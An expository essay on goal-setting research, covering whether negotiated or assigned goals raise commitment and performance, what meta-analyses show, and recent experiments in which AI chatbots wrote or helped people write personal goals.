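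Suppose five workers in the assembly shop share one testing machine. Each test takes 40 seconds, so the machine can handle 90 units an hour, or 18 for each worker. The supervisor sees that everyone makes 18 units an hour and sets a goal of 20, thinking they could try harder. One worker knows that units of different models arrive in mixed order, so the machine spends part of those 40 seconds resetting itself. If the workers tested each model in a batch, a test would take 30 seconds on average, and the machine could handle 120 units an hour, or 24 for each worker.

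Suppose also that each worker can assemble 19 units an hour at his present level of commitment and 21 if he is more committed. His output is the lower of his assembly speed and his share of the machine's capacity.

| Workers' commitment | Output with mixed models | Output with batches |
|---|---|---|
| Present level (19 assembled) | 18 | 19 |
| Higher level (21 assembled) | 18 | 21 |

Greater commitment alone adds no output, because the extra units pile up in front of the machine. Batching alone adds one unit an hour, and the two together add three. A supervisor who negotiates the goal and never hears about the machine could easily conclude that participation is a waste of time, while one who does hear about it might become enthusiastic about participation. Either supervisor could learn about the machine without negotiating the goal, by asking what is slowing the work down, and then assign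 a goal of 20.

The sequence can fail at the start if the worker doesn't know about the problem. He may never have seen the machine test a long run of one model, or he may blame the delays on a slow colleague. Negotiating with him could still increase his commitment, but the supervisor would learn nothing about the bottleneck.

The worker in the example may instead keep quiet about what he knows, because once the machine is faster, the supervisor may raise the goal to 24 without raising the worker's pay. When Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss.

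People also fail to share information when they have no reason to hide it. In a 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that each member had only some of the facts in the best candidate's favor, fewer than a quarter of the groups did. Groups tend to spend their time on facts that everyone already knows. People meeting about the goal could spend their time on the Friday delivery, which everyone has heard about, and never discuss the machine.

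The supervisor may not act on what the worker tells her. People generally give advice less weight than it deserves. Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer found in 1997 that people typically moved their judgments only 20 to 30% of the way toward an adviser's. The supervisor may also agree with the worker but lack the authority to act, for instance if the sales department decides the order in which models are made, or she may be consulting him only for show.

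Finally, the new plan might not be an improvement. If sorting the units takes each worker three minutes an hour, his assembly speed falls by 5%. More committed workers then produce about 20 units an hour, still well above 18, but workers at the present level of commitment produce only about 18 and lose the whole gain. Batching might also delay an urgent order for a less common model, a problem that the supervisor can see but the worker may not.

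Four steps can each be likely to succeed even though all four together are not. If each has a 70% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the chance that all four succeed is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. When they do, a shop with highly committed workers gains three units an hour, leaving aside any output lost to sorting. Across many such shops, the average gain from exchanging information would be only about 0.7 units an hour. The average benefit can therefore be small even if the benefit is large in the shops where the information gets through.

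### Why knowledge and motivation are hard to separate

Someone who shares Erez's view can reply that Locke separates knowledge from commitment too sharply. A better strategy also raises confidence, and confident people tend to be more committed to their goals. Once the worker has seen a batch go through the machine at 30 seconds a unit, he has good reason to believe he can make 20 an hour. Latham, Winters and Locke's results support this reply, since self-efficacy was one of the two variables that explained why working out a strategy together helped.

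Confidence can also influence knowledge. In *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation*, Seijts, Latham and colleagues (2004) had 170 business students run a simulated cellular telephone company for 13 simulated years. Each year, the students made decisions on matters such as pricing, advertising and radio capacity, and could pay for information about customers and new technology. Some students had a specific performance goal, others had a specific learning goal, meaning a goal to discover effective strategies, and the rest were told to do their best.

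The learning goal led to the best performance, and both information search and self-efficacy mediated its effect. Seijts and colleagues had reasoned that confident people look for more information, and that useful information improves their results, which makes them more confident. If so, researchers who find both better strategies and more confidence after a discussion can't easily tell which came first. The students worked alone, which shows that a manager can prompt people to look for better strategies without holding a discussion.

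How much credit each effect gets depends partly on how researchers do the accounting. Suppose participation improves people's strategies by 0.6 standard deviations. An improvement of one standard deviation in strategy raises performance directly by 0.4 standard deviations and also raises confidence by 0.5, and an increase of one standard deviation in confidence raises performance by 0.2. The total effect of participation on performance is then

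(0.6 × 0.4) + (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30.

Researchers who agree on every number can still disagree about how much of the benefit of participation is motivational if they define a motivational effect differently. One who counts everything that passes through confidence as motivational will credit motivation with a fifth of the benefit, while one who asks what would have happened if nobody had exchanged information will credit all of it to knowledge.

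This analysis can also understate the effect of motivation. A worker may work out why the machine is slow because he cares about reaching 20 units. If researchers measure only his strategy, they will attribute the whole improvement to what he knew, even though his commitment led him to learn it.

Locke argued in a 2000 paper that cognition and motivation depend on each other, and that a single model can explain why studies of goals and strategies get such different results. If people already know how to do a task and nobody measures their knowledge, the goal seems to affect performance directly. If the goal leads them to acquire knowledge and researchers measure it, the goal's effect disappears once the analysis controls for that knowledge. If the knowledge comes from another source, it combines with the goal, as when greater commitment in the assembly shop improved performance only after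 the workers started testing in batches.

This weakens the claim that participation works through knowledge rather than motivation. It weakens Locke's practical advice less, because a supervisor can share information without giving anyone a say in the goal. To test that advice, researchers could give two groups the same goals, have one work out a strategy for a complex task, and then teach it to the other, which took no part in the discussion. Latham and Steele passed on methods like this, but those methods made no difference to output. Locke would expect the second group to do about as well as the first, though Erez and Arad's results with a secret ballot give reason to expect it to do worse.

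## What the meta-analyses say about participation, commitment and performance

Most experiments on participation have been too small to detect a modest benefit. A meta-analysis can partly overcome this by averaging the results of many studies and giving the larger ones more weight, but averaging doesn't remove flaws that the studies share.

### Pooling Latham's experiments

A year before the joint experiments appeared, Mento, Steel and Karren (1987), in *A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance*, searched the research from 1966 to 1984 for studies that compared assigned with participatively set goals. Seven studies, with 343 people, reported enough statistics to combine. On average, people who had helped set their goals performed 0.21 standard deviations better. In one of the studies, these people had also set harder goals. Without that study, the advantage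 was 0.20, based on six studies of 267 people in which both groups had equally hard goals.

Latham was an author of all seven studies. He had concluded from experiments like these that participation does not affect performance when goals are equally hard, but the average result across the seven slightly favors Erez's view.

The evidence that participation helps is weak. With 267 people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.04 to 0.44, so the data are compatible with no benefit. Four of the six studies favored participation and two favored assigned goals. If participation had no effect, at least four would still favor it about a third of the time.

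One of the six studies was the brainstorming experiment with the confusing directions, in which students who negotiated their goals apparently gained by asking more questions. Sixty of its 90 students had a goal, so they made up more than a fifth of the people in the comparison. The experiment found a significant difference, and with groups of 30, a difference must be about half a standard deviation or more to be significant. The other five studies would then average a difference of no more than about 0.12 standard deviations.

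Mento and colleagues could not include some studies because they lacked the necessary statistics, and these studies mostly found no difference. One was Latham's arithmetic experiment, with about 65 people. Counting its effect as zero would lower the overall average from 0.20 to 0.16. Mento and colleagues called their result inconclusive.

An advantage of 0.20 would still be worth having. They equate it with a 4% increase in productivity, assuming the standard deviation of output is a fifth of the average. In the assembly shop, a worker who makes 20 units an hour would make 0.8 more. He would lose 10 units to a half-hour meeting about his goal and make them up in about 13 hours. Even if the supervisor's time costs as much as his, the gain would cover the cost of the meeting within a week. But the supervisor can't tell from 267 people whether to expect 4%, 8% or nothing, and she might get the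 same gain from a two-minute explanation.

A goal's difficulty matters more than whether it is negotiated. The same review found an advantage of 0.58 standard deviations for hard goals over easy ones, and 0.44 for specific, hard goals over vague goals or none. A similar meta-analysis by Tubbs in 1986 found strong effects of hard and measurable goals but no direct effect of participation on productivity, according to *Participation does (not) harm*, an article by the management consultancy HRpepper.

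### Participation in other decisions

Other reviewers have looked at participation in general, which includes having a say in work methods, schedules and company policy. In 1986, Katherine Miller and Peter Monge reported that participation had an average correlation of .15 with productivity and .34 with job satisfaction. Participation in goal setting did not have a strong effect on productivity.

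In some of the research behind such figures, employees rate both how much say they have and how well they work. An employee who likes his boss may give high ratings to both, which creates a correlation even if participation has no effect on performance. When John Wagner and Richard Gooding examined this problem in 1987, they found a correlation of only about .11 between participation and performance in studies that measured performance objectively.

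A correlation of .11 corresponds to a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, almost the same as the estimate from Latham's experiments. The correlation is also close to the .12 in the earlier illustration of Erez's two-step model, so a small overall effect is consistent with that model. But participation could also have an effect of this size by leading people to share knowledge, so the result doesn't confirm the model.

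On closer analysis, all 11 reviews of participation available by the mid-1990s supported the same conclusion, although they had seemed to conflict. Participation can affect performance and satisfaction, but the average effect is small enough to raise doubts about its practical value.

One form of participation, the quality circle, may work better than the average. In a quality circle, a small group of employees meets regularly to find and solve problems in their own work. In *Effects of Participation in Decision Making on Performance and Employee Attitudes*, Pereira and Osburn (2007) pooled 42 samples and found that quality circles had a moderate effect on job performance and a small one on attitudes. For participation in general, Miller and Monge had found a stronger link to satisfaction than to productivity. Locke's view of participation can explain the difference, because quality circles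 exist to exchange knowledge about the work. However, a company that starts quality circles may well be making other improvements at the same time.

The averages may also understate the benefit of participation in workplaces where it is normal. Weber, Unterrainer and Hoege (2019) point out that most reviews, including those by Miller and Monge and by Wagner and Gooding, left out democratic enterprises. The averages therefore come mainly from conventional companies. Erez's research in Israel suggests that this omission matters, because she found that group participation worked best in the kibbutzim and assigned goals worked best in private companies.

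### Later reviews of goal setting

Later reviews have generally found no clear difference between ways of setting goals. Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends (2011) pooled 49 effects of group goals in *The effect of goal setting on group performance*. Group goals raised group performance by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, and specific, difficult goals raised it by 0.80 compared with nonspecific goals. The researchers expected participation in setting goals to change the effect, but it did not.

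That result is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion Latham and Erez reached together. According to a blogger's summary, Elegant Hack's *The effect of goal setting on group performance*, Kleingeld and colleagues counted tell-and-sell goals as participative and expected them to work better than goals set in a "tell" manner. If curt orders generally work worse than both explanation and negotiation, dividing the studies this way should have shown it. Perhaps members of a group encourage one another even when the experimenter doesn't. Reviewers also have trouble identifying curt orders, because articles seldom reproduce everything an experimenter said.

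Whether individual goals served the group mattered much more. Goals that encouraged members to maximize their own performance lowered group performance by 1.75 standard deviations, while goals for contributing to the group raised it by 1.20. If five assemblers share a testing machine, for example, one might reach his own target by keeping the others away from it. The first average comes from only six effects and the second from only four, so their exact sizes are doubtful.

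Barends, Janssen and Velghe (2016) drew on 34 meta-analyses and 19 other studies in *Rapid evidence assessment of the research literature*, a report for the CIPD, a professional body for human resources. They found no clear support for the assumption that participatively set or self-set goals improve performance more than assigned ones. They relied partly on work by Harkins and Lowe, who found that goals set by an experimenter were more powerful than self-set goals, and that the prospect of evaluation by the experimenter motivated people more than the chance to evaluate themselves.

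Assigned goals may also work because employees expect to be evaluated. A worker who receives a goal of 20 units knows that someone will probably check whether he reaches it. If this explanation is right, assigned goals may lose some of their effect when nobody follows them up. Barends and colleagues add that employees who set their own goals also face some outside evaluation, since it is always present at work. They regard the effects on satisfaction and well-being as less clear, because autonomy is important to both.

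The review by Epton, Currie and Armitage (2017), in *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change*, took in health, sport and education as well as work. It covered 384 comparisons from randomized trials, with 16,523 people. Adding a goal improved results by an average of 0.34 standard deviations, and it made no difference whether people set the goal themselves, agreed on it with someone or received it from someone else. Epton and colleagues suggest that people may have set themselves poor goals, or had too little time to work out good ones with others. (In one passage they nevertheless recommend that someone else set the goal, which doesn't follow from their finding of no difference.)

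Epton and colleagues found that goals had larger effects when people set them publicly and when the goals belonged to a group, as in Lewin's experiments with food. But they compared different studies rather than people randomly assigned to public or private goals, so the studies with public goals may have differed in other ways, such as the task or the participants' age. The same caution applies to their finding that it didn't matter who set the goal. Latham compared assigned and negotiated goals within the same experiment, which gives better evidence, though from far fewer people.

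### What raises commitment

In 1987, John Hollenbeck and Howard Klein proposed an expectancy model of goal commitment, which resembles the expectancy-value theory of motivation described earlier. In its simplest form, it multiplies how attractive it is to reach the goal by how strongly the person expects to reach it:

commitment = attractiveness × expectancy.

Commitment is modeled as the product of how much people value a goal and how likely they think they are to reach it. This means nobody commits to a goal that is worthless to them or that they are sure they will miss, however high the other factor is.

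The model also explains why it is difficult to get people to commit to hard goals. The assembly worker introduced earlier was 70% sure of making 20 units an hour and 40% sure of making 25. If both goals have an attractiveness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, his commitment is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 to the first and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the second. To raise his commitment to the second goal to 0.56 through attractiveness alone, the supervisor would have to make its attractiveness 1.4, which is above the scale's maximum. She could instead make him 70% sure that he can reach 25, for example by showing him a faster method.

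Having a say is one of many influences in Hollenbeck and Klein's model. They listed freedom of choice among the things that make a goal attractive, along with rewards, competition and other people's knowledge of the goal. They thought a supportive supervisor could raise expectancy, while complex tasks and obstacles could lower it. Negotiation might affect both attractiveness and expectancy. A worker may value a goal more because he helped choose it, and may become more confident by talking through the work. He may also bargain the goal down to one he is sure of reaching.

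In *The Role of Commitment in the Success of Goal Setting*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, Rakestraw tested the model's two main factors by varying how attractive a goal was and how likely people were to reach it. Raising either increased commitment. Because Rakestraw varied both factors deliberately, the result is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey finding that committed people are also confident.

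The pooled evidence also supports the model. In a 1992 meta-analysis, Wofford, Goodwin and Premack identified three antecedents of commitment, or conditions that come before it and may influence it: self-efficacy, the expectation of reaching the goal, and task difficulty. *Goal commitment and the goal-setting process* (Klein, Wesson and colleagues, 1999) combined 83 independent samples to study the antecedents and consequences of commitment. Barends and colleagues cite this review as showing that commitment depends on how important or attractive a goal seems and on whether people believe they have the skills to reach it. They also cite it for the idea that people are more committed when they can choose their own goals. This idea applies most directly to self-set goals, since a worker who has negotiated a goal with a supervisor may have had much less choice.

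Participation probably influences commitment less than attractiveness and expectancy do. In the model, it works by changing one or both of them. In the joint experiments, its benefit depended on what the other students heard about the goal and the task. In Gescheidle's Air Force survey, self-efficacy predicted commitment but participation did not.

Questionnaires may exaggerate the importance of expectancy because some questions about commitment may partly measure expectancy too. DeShon and Landis criticize the standard commitment scale for this, and Epton and colleagues raise a similar concern. If the measures overlap, commitment and expectancy scores will correlate even among people whose confidence has no effect on their determination. The five-item scale reduces this problem, but it came too late for the studies in the 1992 and 1999 reviews.

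The model did less well in a workplace where pay depended on output. *Determinants of goal commitment in an incentive-paid workforce*, a 1993 Virginia Tech thesis, tested a revised version and found no support for any of the proposed causes of commitment among individual workers. When the analysis treated each team as a single case, the results supported all but one of the hypotheses but could not establish cause and effect. Averaging over a team cancels out some of the random error in individual answers, which may make a real pattern easier to see. But teams differ in their supervisors and their work, and either could make a whole team both more confident and more committed.

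Little of this research covers goals that people choose for themselves. *Antecedents of Educational Goal Commitment* (2012) notes that researchers have mainly studied the causes of commitment to assigned goals. The pooled results are therefore most useful to a supervisor who has already decided to assign a goal and wants people to commit to it.

### Whether commitment changes the effect of a hard goal

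Goal-setting theory holds that a hard goal improves performance only if people are committed to it. In statistical terms, commitment moderates the effect of difficulty. Researchers can test this with the equation

performance = a + b₁(difficulty) + b₂(commitment) + b₃(difficulty × commitment).

The last term, the interaction, is the important one. When difficulty rises by one unit, performance changes by b₁ + b₃(commitment), so b₃ is how much each extra point of commitment increases the effect of difficulty. If b₃ is zero, a harder goal has the same effect at every level of commitment. If it is positive, more committed people respond more to a harder goal.

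The table gives an invented example for the assembly shop. Difficulty is the number of units by which the goal exceeds 16, and commitment runs from 1 to 5. The coefficients are a = 16, b₁ = −0.3, b₂ = 0 and b₃ = 0.2.

| Goal (units an hour) | Output at commitment 1 | Output at commitment 2.5 | Output at commitment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 20 | 15.6 | 16.8 | 18.0 |
| 24 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |

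Each extra unit in the goal adds half a unit to output when commitment is 4, but lowers output slightly when commitment is 1, as Erez and Zidon found when people rejected the goals. Commitment doesn't affect the output of workers with the easy goal of 16, because they would produce that much anyway.

Donovan and Radosevich (1998), in *The moderating role of goal commitment on the goal difficulty performance relationship*, pooled the available tests of the interaction between goal difficulty and commitment. They observed that almost everyone considered commitment vital to goal setting, but few researchers had tested whether it played this role, and their conclusions were inconsistent. On average, the interaction explained less than 3% of the variance in performance between people.

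An interaction can be important in practice even if it explains very little variance. Suppose that half the workers in the example have a goal of 16 and half a goal of 24, that their commitment averages 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and that output varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of 4 units. The harder goal adds 4.8 units for a worker whose commitment is one standard deviation above average and only 1.6 for one who is equally far below. The effect is three times as large for the more committed worker, yet the interaction explains only about 3% of the variance in output. Most of the rest comes from other differences between workers, such as skill.

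Errors in measuring commitment reduce the figure further. With an internal consistency of about .75, a quarter of the variation in commitment scores would be random error, and the interaction would explain about 2.4%.

Barends and colleagues claim that goal setting fails completely without commitment, but a few sentences later they cite Donovan and Radosevich's review as failing to support this. The review's result counts against their claim, but it doesn't show that commitment is unimportant.

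Klein and colleagues' review, published the following year, is usually cited as support for the interaction. In 2002, Locke and Latham cited it for the statement that commitment matters most when goals are difficult. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because many experimenters give everyone a hard goal. In the example, each point of commitment adds 1.6 units to the output of workers with a goal of 24. A researcher who gave every worker that goal would find that more committed workers produced more, but she couldn't estimate b₃, because difficulty wouldn't vary. Her study could contribute to a review of the consequences of commitment but not to a test of the interaction.

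The way researchers measure commitment also affects their results. In *Commitment as a Moderator of the Goal-Performance Relation*, Tubbs (1993) noted that most attempts to confirm that commitment moderates the effect of goals on performance had failed, and asked whether the theory or the measures were at fault. Across three studies, Tubbs found that the theory was right but applied to only one of three closely related things that researchers had called commitment. A worker can like a goal, decide to aim for it, or keep pursuing it after a setback, and a questionnaire that mixes these may miss an effect that only one of them has.

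Donovan and Radosevich also found that results differed between self-reports and discrepancy measures, which compare the assigned goal with the one the person is pursuing. If a worker aims for 17 whether his supervisor assigns 20 or 24, his output will probably be about the same in both cases. A discrepancy measure can therefore show that people work toward the goals they hold, which nobody disputes, but not that two people aiming for 24 will perform differently if one is more determined.

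More surprisingly, Epton and colleagues found in 2017 that goals had smaller effects in trials that asked people about their commitment before the task. They suggest that being asked may make some people realize they aren't committed. They also wrote that no earlier meta-analysis had examined commitment, overlooking both reviews from the 1990s.

Trials that combined a goal with a technique for strengthening commitment also had smaller effects than trials of goals alone, at 0.20 standard deviations compared with 0.34. But the trials with a commitment technique averaged about 213 people per comparison, while those of goals alone averaged about 43. Small trials often overestimate effects, since researchers are more likely to publish the ones that happen to succeed, and Epton and colleagues found signs of this in their data. The difference therefore doesn't show that encouraging commitment backfires.

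### How a narrow range hides an effect

Erez's invitation to refuse a goal let commitment vary more, which made a link between commitment and performance easier to find. Statisticians call too little variation range restriction.

If commitment and performance correlate .35 in one group, commitment explains about 12% of the variance in performance (the square of .35), and other causes account for the remaining 88%. If commitment varies only half as much in a second group, but each point of it has the same effect on performance, the correlation will be lower. Variance depends on the square of the spread, so commitment now contributes a quarter as much, about 3 parts, while the 88 parts from other causes stay the same. Its share of the variance falls to about 3.4%, and the correlation falls to about .18.

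A researcher needs about 62 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .35, and roughly 230 to have the same chance of detecting one of .18. With 70 participants each, a study where the correlation is .35 would probably find a significant result and a study where it is .18 probably wouldn't, even if people in both respond to commitment in exactly the same way.

Commitment ranged from 1.70 to 6.75 on a seven-point scale in Erez's studies, and from 3.63 to 4.08 on a five-point scale in Latham's. If both scales are converted to run from 0 to 100, Erez's range is 12 to 96 and Latham's is 66 to 77. Latham's figures must be group averages, since individual scores in the toy experiment alone varied more than that. Some of Erez's groups had almost rejected their goals, whereas none of Latham's groups were reluctant.

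Individuals probably differed less than these ranges suggest. In Latham's toy experiment, the standard deviation of acceptance was .69, about a sixth of the width of the scale. If Erez's participants had a standard deviation of 2 points, a third of the width of her scale, their commitment varied about twice as much as that of Latham's participants. A correlation of .35 in her laboratory would then have been about .18 in his.

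Rakestraw likewise argued that earlier tests of Locke's theory failed because researchers had not found or created enough variation in commitment to test it properly. For the dissertation, Rakestraw therefore deliberately made some goals less attractive and less likely to be reached.

Range restriction also makes interactions harder to detect. If commitment varied half as much in the assembly shop example, the interaction would explain less than 1% of the variance in output instead of about 3%. A researcher would then need nearly 800 workers, rather than about 200, for an 80% chance of detecting it. Donovan and Radosevich's average of under 3% may therefore be low partly because so many studies used willing volunteers.

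Latham could answer that the range of commitment in his experiments was narrow because most people accept reasonable goals. If so, a supervisor of typical employees has little to gain from making them more committed, and the lower correlation applies to her. The higher correlation is relevant to a supervisor whose workers are ignoring their targets. Statistical corrections for range restriction estimate it by assuming that each point of commitment has the same effect at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Latham's data can't test this assumption because they include so few reluctant people.

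## Personal goals written by an AI system

Latham and Erez agreed in 1988 that explaining a goal to people works about as well as negotiating it with them. Their evidence came from students doing a researcher's task, and managers have applied the conclusion to employees. People now also ask AI systems to write personal goals for them, which no employer requires them to meet. A worker who accepts a goal of 20 units an hour as part of the job may see no reason to accept a chatbot's goals for his free time.

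### An experiment with New Year goals

Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, recruited 470 American adults who had not yet made resolutions for 2026. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including what had felt rewarding and frustrating. One randomly chosen group then read a short definition of SMART goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used each person's reflection to write three SMART goals in the first person. These participants retyped the goals word for word so that both groups typed a similar amount.

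The AI's goals were better formed. A second AI model scored them 4.69 out of 5 on the SMART criteria, compared with 3.70 for the goals people wrote themselves. Human raters found a similar gap in a sample of 90 goals. The participants' own ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were mostly higher for the goals they had written.

| Average rating | Wrote their own goals | Received the AI's goals | Difference in standard deviations |
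|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Importance | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence of reaching the goal | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
| Clarity | 6.07 | 6.18 | −0.15 (not significant) |

The gap in commitment is very large for this field, but commitment varied about twice as much among people who received goals from the AI as among those who wrote their own. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, about one recipient in six was at least as committed as the average person who wrote their own goals.

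The SMART score measures a goal's form, so it is a limited guide to quality. *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity* points out that the SMART criteria did not come from a scientific theory, and that goal-setting theory recommends challenging goals, whereas SMART recommends achievable ones. Participants found the AI's goals easier, so Locke and Latham might well have rated them worse in that respect.

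Two weeks later, 332 participants returned. Among those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had taken at least one concrete step toward two or more of them, compared with 46.6% of those who had received goals from the AI. Those who had written their own goals also remembered them better, although the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember.

These figures depend on people's honesty. People who wrote their own goals may have been more embarrassed to admit neglecting them. But exaggeration could explain the whole gap only if about 44 of the 123 people in that group who reported acting on two or more goals had overstated what they did, and nobody in the other group had. That seems unlikely, especially since participants had to describe each action.

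A more serious problem is that people often write down goals they are already pursuing. A woman who goes to the gym every Tuesday may write a goal about exercise and then truthfully report acting on it, even though the goal changed nothing. Excluding people with resolutions would remove only some of these cases. A third group that wrote the reflection but set no goals could have shown how much people would do without them.

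### Psychological ownership

Chi and colleagues attribute the loss of commitment to a loss of psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine". Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks, who developed the concept for research on organizations, described three ways people come to feel ownership of something: controlling it, investing themselves in it, and knowing it intimately. People who write their own goal choose its content, work on it, and know why they preferred it to the alternatives. They do much less of this when they are given a goal, although the participants in this experiment had at least written the reflections on which their goals were based.

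Ownership is different from commitment. People can be committed to a goal someone else picked, and a writer can feel that a half-finished novel is entirely her own without intending to finish it.

To test their explanation, Chi and colleagues used mediation analysis, which multiplies two estimates. The first is the drop in ownership caused by receiving goals, 2.03 points. The second is the difference in commitment between people in the same group whose ownership differs by one point, about 0.64 points based on their results. Multiplying the two gives about 1.3 points, or roughly 85% of the 1.52-point gap in commitment. Ownership also accounted for the gaps in importance and confidence, while the SMART score accounted for none of the three gaps.

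Only the first estimate comes from a randomized comparison, as in the third joint experiment's mediation analysis. Suppose the AI reads that someone spent the spring training for a race and writes her a goal about running, but she hated the training. She will say that the goal doesn't feel like hers and that she isn't committed to it. Another participant receives a goal that happens to suit him and rates both his ownership and his commitment highly. Across many participants, ownership and commitment will rise and fall together even if neither affects the other, because both depend on whether the AI guessed correctly.

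The follow-up adds only a little support for the claim that ownership led participants to act. Participants rated their ownership two weeks before they reported what they had done, so their actions can't have caused those ratings. Chi and colleagues therefore consider the causal direction unambiguous, but a badly chosen goal could still have lowered both ownership and action. Ownership also accounted for only 32% of the effect on action, and the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could be close to zero.

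An older experiment suggests that choosing a goal oneself matters as well as wording it oneself. Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, had people write at least five goals of their own and enter them into a planning program, which only recommended which one to work on first. Their median motivation to pursue the recommended goal was 6.3 out of 10, compared with 8 for people who picked a goal without the program.

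However, people who picked for themselves rated their most important goal, whereas the program tended to recommend small goals that people could finish quickly. When the program chose from the list at random, the median was 6, about the same as when it used the algorithm. People may have been less keen on goals that weren't at the top of their list, whoever or whatever picked them.

Researchers could test ownership more directly by varying it while keeping the goals the same. An AI could write six goals for each person, and researchers could randomly assign some people to choose three and others to receive the three that a program predicted they would choose. The program would have to predict choices well, because comparing only people whose chosen and predicted sets matched would undo the randomization.

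### Chatbots that help people write their own goals

Chi and colleagues recommend that AI systems help people improve their own drafts instead of writing goals for them, but they did not test this. Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) had already tried something similar with 543 people in the UK in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*. Each participant named a personal goal and worked on it with one of five chatbots. The simplest gave two fixed messages on how to write a good goal and a plan for acting on it. The most elaborate guided people step by step, offered examples suited to their goal, and asked for missing details, such as a date.

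The elaborate chatbot helped people write more specific goals and better plans than the simplest chatbot did. On scales from 0 to 4, goal specificity averaged 3.62 with the elaborate chatbot and 2.15 with the simplest, and plan quality averaged 3.24 compared with 0.85. Most of the benefit came from step-by-step guidance and feedback, and the examples added little.

Commitment was no higher with the elaborate chatbot, averaging 3.96 out of 5 compared with 4.22 with the simplest. A drop of 0.26 points would be statistically significant in groups of this size, but the article's own test gives a non-significant drop of 0.10, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Participants who used the elaborate chatbot were also significantly less inclined to act on their plans.

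Even the larger figure is about 0.4 standard deviations, a third of the drop that Chi and colleagues found. Helping people write goals therefore seems to reduce their commitment less than writing goals for them, though the two experiments used different questions and different participants.

Schimpf and colleagues suggest that filling in the details may show people how much work a goal involves, or that so much prompting may make the goal feel less like their own. Lower commitment for the first reason isn't necessarily bad, since someone who realizes in December that she has no time to train for a marathon may be better off than someone who finds out in March. The experiment ended once participants had written their goals, so it didn't measure whether the less committed ones achieved less.

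A later trial, *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026), did follow people up. It asked employed adults to set three career goals. Some talked for about 20 minutes with a chatbot coach built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, some answered written questions on similar topics, and some only entered their goals. Among the 323 people in the final analysis, those with the coach reported 0.33 standard deviations more progress after two weeks than those who only entered their goals. They did not report significantly more progress than those who answered the written questions, and commitment was about the same in all three groups.

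The coach did make people feel more accountable for reaching their goals. According to the mediation analysis, this accounted for 0.15 points of extra progress over the written questions, although the total difference between the groups was only about 0.11 points. When the researchers added goal specificity to the analysis, specificity accounted for a further 0.27 points. The estimates can exceed the total because the analysis is based on the assumption that something unmeasured worked in the opposite direction. Results like these, including the figures for ownership, depend heavily on which explanations researchers measure.

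### Whether these results conflict with Latham's

Researchers built much of goal-setting theory on assigned goals, and Latham's participants generally committed to goals that other people had negotiated. Chi and colleagues nevertheless say the theory assumes that people set their own goals, and they regard their findings as a limit on it. Their findings would conflict with Latham's only if the AI's goals resembled his assigned ones, and the two differed in several ways.

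Unlike Latham, Chi and colleagues did not keep the goals equally difficult. This probably doesn't explain the drop in commitment, since the AI's goals were easier, but it makes the difference in action harder to interpret.

The larger difference is that Latham's experimenters set only the level of performance, while GPT-5.2 also chose the task. Everyone in Latham's arithmetic experiment averaged ratings, whoever set the target. GPT-5.2 decided whether a person should spend the spring on her health, her work or her friendships. Latham's method of giving one person's goal to another can't remove this difference, because few people would commit to a stranger's personal goal, such as phoning his sister every Sunday. An experimenter could instead let all participants choose an activity and have the AI set the target for half of them.

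Hollenbeck and Klein's model of commitment can explain much of the result without ownership. If the ratings for importance and confidence stand for attractiveness and expectancy, and are converted to run from 0 to 1, the model gives

own goals: 0.88 × 0.78 = 0.69

AI's goals: 0.65 × 0.66 = 0.43.

That is a fall of about 37%, compared with about 30% for actual commitment on the same scale. The drop in importance alone would have lowered the product by 26%, and the drop in confidence alone by 15%. This calculation is rough because it treats ratings as exact quantities, but it suggests that the AI's main failure was choosing goals people didn't much want.

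The AI also gave no reasons for its goals. The researchers' prompt asked only for three goals, so participants never learned why the AI had chosen them or why they might be achievable. In this respect the goals resembled Erez's curt "tell" instructions. With a script closer to Latham's, the AI might have reminded a participant that she had felt best in the months when she ran, and pointed out that she had managed two runs a week in June, so three would be hard but possible. Chi and colleagues' results therefore don't contradict the 1988 conclusion, which applied only to goals that come with an explanation.

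Reassurance might have mattered most to people with little self-confidence. The part of the commitment gap attributed to ownership was 1.57 points among people with low general self-efficacy and 1.01 among those with high general self-efficacy. In the third joint experiment, how the goal was set also affected the students who had done poorly while practicing.

Finally, it is unclear what authority a chatbot has to assign anyone a goal. Employees accept orders within Barnard's zone of indifference as part of taking a job, but people haven't agreed to take orders from a chatbot about their private lives. Salancik thought a supervisor could raise people's confidence by assigning them a goal, and Elston, in a McMaster University master's thesis on exercise, found that people were more confident about assigned goals than about ones they set themselves. A chatbot may be less able to raise confidence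 this way, because a model that has read only a short reflection on someone's year has little basis for judging what that person can do.

People don't ignore chatbots altogether. In Schimpf and colleagues' coaching trial, participants coached by a chatbot felt some accountability, though the reported differences imply that it averaged only about 4 out of 7, the midpoint of the scale. Those participants had chosen their own goals, so the trial doesn't show whether people would feel accountable to a chatbot for goals it had chosen.

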